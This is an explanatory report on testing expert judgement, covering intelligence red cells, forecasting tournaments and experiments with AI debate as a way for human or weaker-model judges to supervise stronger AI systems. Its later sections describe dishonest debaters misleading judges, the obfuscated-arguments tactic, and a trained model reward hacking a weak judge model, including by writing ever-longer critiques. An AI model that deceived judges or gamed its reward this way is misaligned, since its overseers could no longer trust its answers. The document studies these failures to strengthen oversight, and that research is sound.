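Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the CIA's head of analysis to set up a red cell. This small unit, outside the main analytical offices, was working within days. Tenet's support gave it standing, but it had no authority over anyone else's conclusions. Its papers were meant to provoke thought rather than to give the agency's best judgement.

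In two declassified papers from March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the Red Cell considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein went into exile. In 2010 WikiLeaks published two more Red Cell papers, including one on what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. These papers cover possibilities that an ordinary assessment might leave out, but they do not show that the Red Cell corrected a mistaken estimate.

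The unit did not prevent the worst failure of the period, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the agencies issued when the unit had existed for a year. This does not prove that the unit failed at its job, because it could choose its topics and had no duty to review every estimate. In 2005, the presidential commission on the Iraq failure still asked for formal contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not argue only for a harder line, which it considered the flaw in Team B.

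### The review before the Abbottabad raid

By the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had traced one of his couriers there and watched a tall man walk in the courtyard, but nobody had identified the man. The CIA had already asked its own people to look for other explanations, but Michael Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, argued that a fresh group should test the case before President Obama decided whether to send troops.

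Leiter assembled a few analysts who had not worked on the search and gave them a few days to review the evidence. They could advise but not stop the operation. They considered whether the courier might be hiding someone else or have left al-Qaeda, and concluded that bin Laden was still the best explanation. They were less confident than the CIA's lead analysts, some of whom put the probability above 90%. The lowest estimate in Leiter's group was about 40%.

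The raid found bin Laden, so people remember the review as a success, even though its members had lowered the estimated odds that he was there. One outcome cannot show whether they were too cautious. If the target were present in only five of ten cases with equally thin evidence, estimates near 50% would have been excellent. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, was also more doubtful than the lead analysts, so Obama would have heard doubts without the review. Obama later put the odds at about 55 to 45. The review may have strengthened his sense of the risk, but it did not change the decision.

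### Access, authority and independence

Access to evidence matters, as it does for outside reviewers at AI companies, but these cases do not suggest that it is enough. Team B saw the agencies' data and made larger errors than the agencies did. Judging by the published accounts, the head of the Israeli unit could reach the country's leaders but argued from the general strategic situation, while V had detailed evidence about the plan but less standing. A challenger who has detailed evidence and can reach leaders is more likely to be useful.

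None of the challengers had the power to change an official estimate. Giving them that power would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to challenge them. A more modest power would be the right to a written reply from the people whose judgement is in question, which would at least make it harder to ignore a warning without giving a reason.

Independence is hard to arrange. A unit needs a powerful patron to gain access, but the patron can also shrink it or appoint someone unlikely to mount a serious challenge. Outside sponsors may favor a particular answer, as the advisory board did in 1976. Choosing people with different views helps, but does not ensure that any of them is right.

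### Successes, failures and missing comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a systematic evaluation of whether red cells make intelligence judgements more accurate. The existing histories and case studies don't compare challenged judgements with similar ones that went unchallenged. Cases also become famous because of how they ended. A challenger may be right because of luck, private information or habitual pessimism, none of which shows that the procedure works.

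The Red Cell's output shows how easily luck could mislead. One of its March 2003 papers was number 107. If the numbers ran in sequence, the unit had produced about six papers a month. Suppose each of 107 papers described a separate event with only a 2% chance of happening. The chance that at least one of the events would happen is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁷ ≈ 88%

That paper would look prophetic afterwards, even if the unit had no special foresight. The Israeli unit's warnings from September 2023 are likewise hard to interpret without knowing how often it had predicted trouble that never came.

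The Israeli history proposes judging the unit by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, not by whether its own assessments prove correct, according to INSS. This is a reasonable aim for a unit that has to argue the opposite case, but agencies would still need evidence that the unit achieves it. They could compare drafts before and after a challenge to see whether analysts changed their reasoning or merely added a caveat. To test accuracy, both sides would have to record probabilities before the outcome was known, over many questions, including those that everyone later forgot.

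## Forecasting training, teams and averaging

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. Thousands of people recorded probabilities for hundreds of future events, and researchers scored their answers once the outcomes were known. Few structured techniques have had this kind of test. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Its researchers also randomly assigned forecasters to different training and working conditions, which let them test how those conditions affected accuracy.

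### The Brier score

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (forecast probability − result)²

A forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a prime minister will resign by December at 90%. If he resigns, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he stays, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.5 either way.

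Forecasters do best under this rule by giving the probability they really believe. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of 0.42. One who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.50, the same as someone who always answers 50%.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of three training conditions, including no training, and one of three ways of working. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. The researchers recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs, not from intelligence agencies.

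The training took about 45 minutes. In probability training, people learned to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. In scenario training, they learned to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions, and keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 10% to 12% lower than untrained ones in the first two years and 6% to 7% lower in the last two. These figures include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so they could be slightly biased if training affected who kept going. But Mellers and her co-authors also found a clear benefit in the larger sample.

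Mellers and colleagues found scenario training less effective than probability training, while Chang and colleagues found no difference between them. The scenario training closely resembled courses that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. Something close to ordinary training in structured techniques may therefore improve forecasts, although we can't tell from the experiment which part of it helped. The rule that probabilities must add up to 100% may account for much of the improvement. The training was also compared with no instruction at all, which is easier to beat than the sensible prompts that the control group received in the British trial of ACH.

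Some volunteers worked entirely alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Team members shared news, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning. They were the most accurate, and the people who worked entirely alone were the least. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the benefit of working in a team or a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, at roughly 10%. Teams also received extra training in giving constructive criticism, so the effect is not due to conversation alone.

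For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, in five teams of "superforecasters". The table shows average Brier scores from that year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
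| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In the middle of a question's life, superforecasters had about half the score of untrained people working alone (lower is better). The comparison was not randomised, because the researchers chose superforecasters for their past success and had no group of equally successful forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Nobody can say how much of their lead came from talent, effort, good teammates or the flattering title. Their first-year success was evidently not just luck, because their later results did not fall back towards the average.

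### Averaging and shared errors

The largest gain came from how the researchers combined the forecasts. Their best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by 35% over an unweighted average. The project's best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. The gains from training, teams and the algorithm are relative to different baselines, so they can't be added together.

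Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the right answer is 50% and two people say 40% and 60%, their average is exactly right. If they say 60% and 70%, their average is 65%, which is no closer than they were on average. For a group of equally accurate people:

squared error of the average = squared error of one person × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people and r is how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the errors are unrelated, averaging ten people's forecasts cuts the squared error to 10% of one person's. If r is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts it only to 55%, and adding more people can't get it below 50%. If r is 1, everyone makes the same error and averaging doesn't reduce it.

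Whether forecasters share information also determines whether it makes sense to push their average towards an extreme. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each reads a different, independent report that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each then forecasts 70%, so the average is also 70%. Someone who had read all three reports would multiply the odds, (7 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 12.7, and arrive at 93%. The average is too close to 50% because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If all three had read the same report, 70% would be right, and pushing the average higher would make it less accurate.

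The teams' success is surprising given this, since people who talk to one another are likely to make similar mistakes. Mellers and her co-authors conclude that their results strongly contradict the case for keeping forecasters independent. But the scores in the table are for individuals, and the main advantage of independence appears only after averaging. Suppose teamwork lowers each person's squared error by 20% but raises r from 0 to 0.3. The average of ten team members would then have almost three times the squared error of the average of ten independent forecasters (0.30 compared with 0.10). The tournament shows that teams made their members better forecasters, but this doesn't establish whether a team's average beats that of the same number of people working alone.

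Forecasters shared an error on a first-year question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31, equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Averaging could not have helped much, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. The 20% forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

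### Corrections that go too far

Structured techniques aim to remove biases, but a bias usually has an opposite, and correcting one may cause the other. In a 2018 critique, Mandel and Tetlock argue that warning analysts about overconfidence may simply make them less confident about everything, including judgements they were already too cautious about. A general warning about confirmation bias might likewise lead to endless second-guessing.

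Training against overconfidence can make an underconfident analyst's forecasts worse. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. Her average Brier score on those events is 0.34, whereas forecasting 80% would score 0.32. If a course on overconfidence persuades her to say 60% instead, her score worsens to 0.40.

Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 2,000 strategic intelligence forecasts by Canadian analysts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident and that making them more extreme removed much of the problem. The tournament's volunteers, by contrast, were somewhat overconfident, and training that included a warning about overconfidence improved their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The same warning could harm underconfident analysts, so an agency would need to measure its analysts'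 forecasts before deciding which correction to teach. The critique presents this harm as a hypothesis to test, and the Canadian study shows only that some analysts are underconfident, not that the warning would make their forecasts worse.

Mandel and Tetlock also object that the techniques neglect noise, the random variation in how people judge the same evidence. A procedure with many subjective steps, such as rating every cell of an ACH matrix, creates more opportunities for noise. Averaging judgments reduces noise whatever its source, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which way people are biased.

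### Fixed steps or a flexible tool

A procedure might also do better if it let people choose the order of their work. ACH has analysts follow the same eight steps whatever the problem. A 2021 experiment, also funded by IARPA, compared unaided reasoning with two kinds of support in a web application. One was a typical structured technique with steps in a set order. The other was TRACE, a platform the researchers had designed to support reasoning without imposing a sequence.

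People using TRACE reasoned better than people in either of the other conditions. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. But they were testing their own platform, and their participants were people with degrees recruited from an online marketplace, not analysts. They also measured the quality of reasoning, not the accuracy of forecasts. Because they tested a whole platform, the result can't show that flexibility alone improved the reasoning. The experiment is a reason to doubt that analysts need a fixed sequence, but it is much weaker evidence than the tournament that a method leads to more accurate conclusions.

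### Why these methods may have done better

Scoring the forecasts let the researchers discard approaches that didn't work. They tested several in the first year and kept the most effective ones for the second. The agencies had no comparable way to find out that an ACH scoring rule was misleading analysts.

The content of the training may also matter. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes, another way of using base rates, had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with labelled explanations. Easier questions may explain some of this gap, since common events have more precedents. In the British trial, by contrast, most ACH users ignored the base rates.

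Feedback is a less certain explanation. All forecasters, including the control group, could see their Brier scores and a leader board, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of feedback. A previous year of scored forecasting did not make people significantly more accurate, and in the third year untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers (0.36 compared with 0.33). People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but this may only mean that motivated people update more and forecast better. Feedback may help people who have learned how to use it, but scores alone were apparently not enough to improve accuracy.

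### Narrow questions and broad judgements

All these results concern questions with a deadline and a clear answer. The questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418. Analysts also have to explain why something happened, judge what a foreign leader wants, and describe threats that may take a decade to develop. For some of these judgements, nobody will learn the right answer. The tournament provides little evidence that the same methods would improve them.

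Intelligence agencies have also struggled to make crowd forecasts a systematic part of their analysis, although they sponsored much of the research, according to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022).

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes adding numerical probabilities and precise questions to scenario planning, red-team analysis and other structured techniques. It presents forecasting as a complement to these techniques, not a replacement. Agencies would probably accept this more easily than a replacement, but techniques with poor test results could stay in use, and adding a probability to an ACH matrix would not fix its scoring rule.

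The combination looks more promising for scenarios, which suggest what might happen but not how likely it is. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a procedure in which planners break each scenario down into the forces behind it and the signs that it is under way, then turn those signs into questions for forecasters. A scenario about a border war might lead to the question "Will the army call up reservists before 1 June?" Planners then feed the forecasts back into the scenarios and reconsider their assumptions when an answer surprises them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar process, which the company Cultivate Labs based on structured techniques from US intelligence.

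This resembles the established technique of listing indicators, but adds probabilities and deadlines so that an agency could check whether its indicators were any good. The weak point is using the answers to the narrow questions to answer the broad one. Forecasters might predict the call-up of reservists perfectly and still misjudge the risk of war if the army also calls up reservists for exercises.

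## Experiments with AI debate and human judges

Researchers can score a forecast once the event has happened. A person judging an AI system's answer often has no such check, so in debate a second, equally capable AI system looks for mistakes in the answer. In most trials, human judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard only one side. This improvement does not establish that they did well enough to supervise a system that is usually right.

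### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The game works as follows:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
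5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

After training, the system can stop at step 2 and simply give its answer.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. In the first round, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. In the second, Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after every statement, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. If Alice has no answer to the express service, Bob wins the reward. Over many games, Alice should learn to open with the best destination, because Bob can beat anything worse.

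The judge sees only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. A question about prime numbers shows how much work this could save. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 1,000,000, and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half of the range is also wrong, and Bob says which half. They keep splitting the same way until, after 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

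Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs, but one who watches a long debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. That class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real AI systems do not play perfectly.

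The proposal depends on the assumption that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the opposite is true, the same reward will train systems to lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, but the judge in their own experiment was an image classifier instead of a person. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two opposed programs chose the pixels.

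### Early experiments with people

The first tests with human judges used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges questions about a long passage, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the passage. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because judges saw quotations from the passage in both conditions, the result suggests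 that the arguments added nothing to the quoted evidence.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. For comparison, the judge heard from a single consultant who could also read the story, and whom the researchers assigned to the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both protocols with the AI model GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

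| Experts | Debate | Consultancy | Consultant argues for the right answer | Consultant argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

The figures show the judges' accuracy, and the 88% is calculated from the two figures beside it, assuming an even split. Debate had a clear advantage with human experts (p = .04). It had no advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

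Michael and colleagues expect debate to do better, and consultancy worse, as AI systems become more skilled. Their analysis of the judges' mistakes gives this expectation some support. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. But a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat, and the experiment could not show which side would gain more.

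The judges were also too confident. The researchers scored them with this rule:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start. They chose the right answer at least 74% of the time, but the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 5% loses 4.3 points.

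*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AI models made judges more accurate, which the earlier experiment with debate had not found. It also used questions about a text the judges could not see. With the most persuasive debaters, non-expert human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% unaided. Weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is the best early evidence that debaters arguing for the correct answer have an advantage, at least when they can quote from a text.

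### How the set-up shapes the result

When the text is hidden, a debate gives the judge both facts from the text and a test of each side's reasoning. The unaided judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had neither, so their 28-point disadvantage doesn't show how much the arguing itself contributed. Debate did not help the judges who could look at the passage. Hiding the text probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the later debates were also longer and more interactive. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also concludes from the earlier studies that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking.

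Verified quotations make lying harder because a dishonest debater can misinterpret a sentence in the story but cannot invent one. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate needs some way to check facts, and observed that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. A user who asks an AI system whether a new drug is safe may have no agreed text for settling factual disputes.

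The consultant's instructions matter just as much. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a stand-in for a system that has learned to deceive, and Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case. Their figures also show what would happen with a more reliable consultant:

accuracy with a consultant = 88% × (share of answers that are right) + 60% × (share that are wrong)

At an even split this gives 74%, ten points below debate. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the figure would be about 85%, one point above debate, but always deferring to the consultant would give 90%. The calculation assumes judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way. In practice they would probably trust it more, which would raise their accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong.

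### Weaker AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and developers already use AI models to judge other models' work during training. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debates in which weaker models judged stronger ones, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments. On tasks with no hidden text, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. The study also included open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues report that even this simple protocol was hard to beat reliably.

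In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about a long text by arguing against copies of themselves. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when consultants were trained to persuade a judge. The researchers also introduced a harder comparison for debate, double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest consultancy baseline, which suggests that much of debate's advantage over a single consultant may come from hearing both sides, and less of it from the rebuttals.

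More recent work by Elasky and colleagues points the same way. They used coding problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the second model helped in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this pattern as a general rule. Removing the rebuttals and keeping only a single critique made no measurable difference.

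Debate may matter most in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its true accuracy fell as its reward rose, which researchers call reward hacking. When a copy of the model argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

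This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Defending a lie was easier than exposing it in those runs, and the researchers had to add the word limit to prevent this.

### The newest trials with people

The two newest trials of debate with human judges did not rely on hiding a story from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, and took the correct answers from scientific articles. Copies of the model GPT-4o served as debaters and as consultants with assigned answers. They had reference sources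 to cite, and judges could question them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 people. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to three turns of 100 words and to what the model already knew. The researchers arranged each group so that about half its members began with a false belief about the general subject.

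| Accuracy of judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, debate had a statistically significant ten-point advantage over consultancy. The advantage appeared larger for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), and it was not statistically significant for sceptics alone. But a test of whether the advantage differed between the two groups was inconclusive (p = .13). Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and they differed mainly in how they responded to a consultant.

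Whether the consultant was assigned the correct answer again explains much of the result. Based on Rahman and colleagues' detailed results, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 37% after an incorrect one. By the same arithmetic as before, both consultancy and deference would be more accurate than debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time. The trial therefore supports debate as a protection against a system that is often wrong or deceptive, but it gives no reason to expect debate to improve on the answers of a system that is right nine times in ten. Recchia and colleagues, whose participants knew that the system was usually right, found no overall advantage in showing them arguments for both answers.

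The 16-point improvement in the newer trial is statistically significant (p = .028), but it overstates how well the judges did. They started below 50%, so anything that unsettled their beliefs, even a coin toss, would have raised their accuracy somewhat. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The two protocols ended nine points apart, which could be chance with groups of roughly 90 and 80 people. Two further groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither increase was significant by itself. When all three groups are pooled, accuracy rises from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real but modest benefit.

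Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges did better than one. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the group of people who talked together. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident judges was right 65.3% of the time. This fits the forecasting research, in which combining separate judgements brought large gains. Judges' confidence was also informative, since 74% of those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right.

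AI judges in the same trial did not benefit consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could probably have answered many of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate had less to add.

These two trials are the best guide to how debate now works with human judges, and debate helped in both. Judges were still wrong about 30% to 40% of the time, on fairly simple factual claims. In the newer trial, the researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. Neither trial used debaters trained to win, so the judges did not face the sort of tactics that the critic in the mathematics experiment learned.

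### Arguments too long to check

An honest, well-informed debater can lose to an argument that is too complicated, even when the judge is careful. Barnes and Christiano found this in *Debate update*, when they ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They had found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, they countered ambiguous statements by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, who did not know what had been said since. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

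They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has factors picks a number X and makes two claims: there are no factors below X, and there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each half. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could always say which half was wrong because the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power.

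Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. They were more worried because they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these looked just like honest arguments. Experts are often right for reasons they cannot break into steps a layperson can check, so an honest argument may be just as long and fragile.

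Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. This flawed argument would therefore pass the check 98% of the time, and a sound one would always pass, so passing raises the odds that an argument is sound by a factor of only about 1.02 (1 ÷ 0.98).

### Prover-estimator debate

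One response is to avoid long chains of subclaims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the subclaims but change what the second debater has to do:

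1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her case for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

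In the last round, Alice's reward is:

reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. The verdict is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. Bob gets the opposite reward. Earlier rounds use a similar rule to check that Bob's estimates are consistent from one level to the next.

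Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false one. Here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that they cannot all be true together, so Alice's conclusion fails. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing from obfuscation. If all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time she made the same move.

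Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold his own on average against any dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. The proof that an honest Alice can win requires two further conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

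chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance that any given subclaim is wrong

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could mean that the conclusion is always wrong. Many mathematical proofs are chains of this kind. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it safer but less useful, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

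The result also has practical limits. The computing power that the proof allows Bob grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a given level, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice also shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, it is 1/4⁴, or 1/256, which may be hard to detect amid the noise of training. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

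The theorem also assumes that the person judges the last subclaim correctly. That subclaim should be much simpler than the claims about COVID-19 or mirror life that people judged in the recent trials, but no experiment described here tested whether people can judge such subclaims reliably.

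## A test of confirmation bias in people checking an AI's answers

Unlike the judges in most debate experiments, who had no particular reason to trust either side, people who check an AI system's work usually have a reason to trust it, because they know it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people in this position, and in both, participants did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer.

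### Reading arguments for both answers

In the first experiment, the researchers tried a known remedy for confirmation bias, making people consider the opposite of what they believe. The 192 participants, recruited online, answered four two-choice questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI model, GPT-3.5, had already answered each person's four questions, exactly three of them correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

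Participants first estimated, without help, the probability that each answer was correct. Half of them, chosen at random, then read an argument from the model for each of the two answers. Everyone could question the model freely, but not search the web, before giving final probabilities. The instructions suggested ways to expose unreliable answers, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

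| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the AI | 55% |
| People afterwards | 71% |
| – with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| – without the arguments | 69% |
| AI alone | 75% |

Talking to the AI helped people a great deal, but they would have done better by copying its answers (p = .007). The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = .43).

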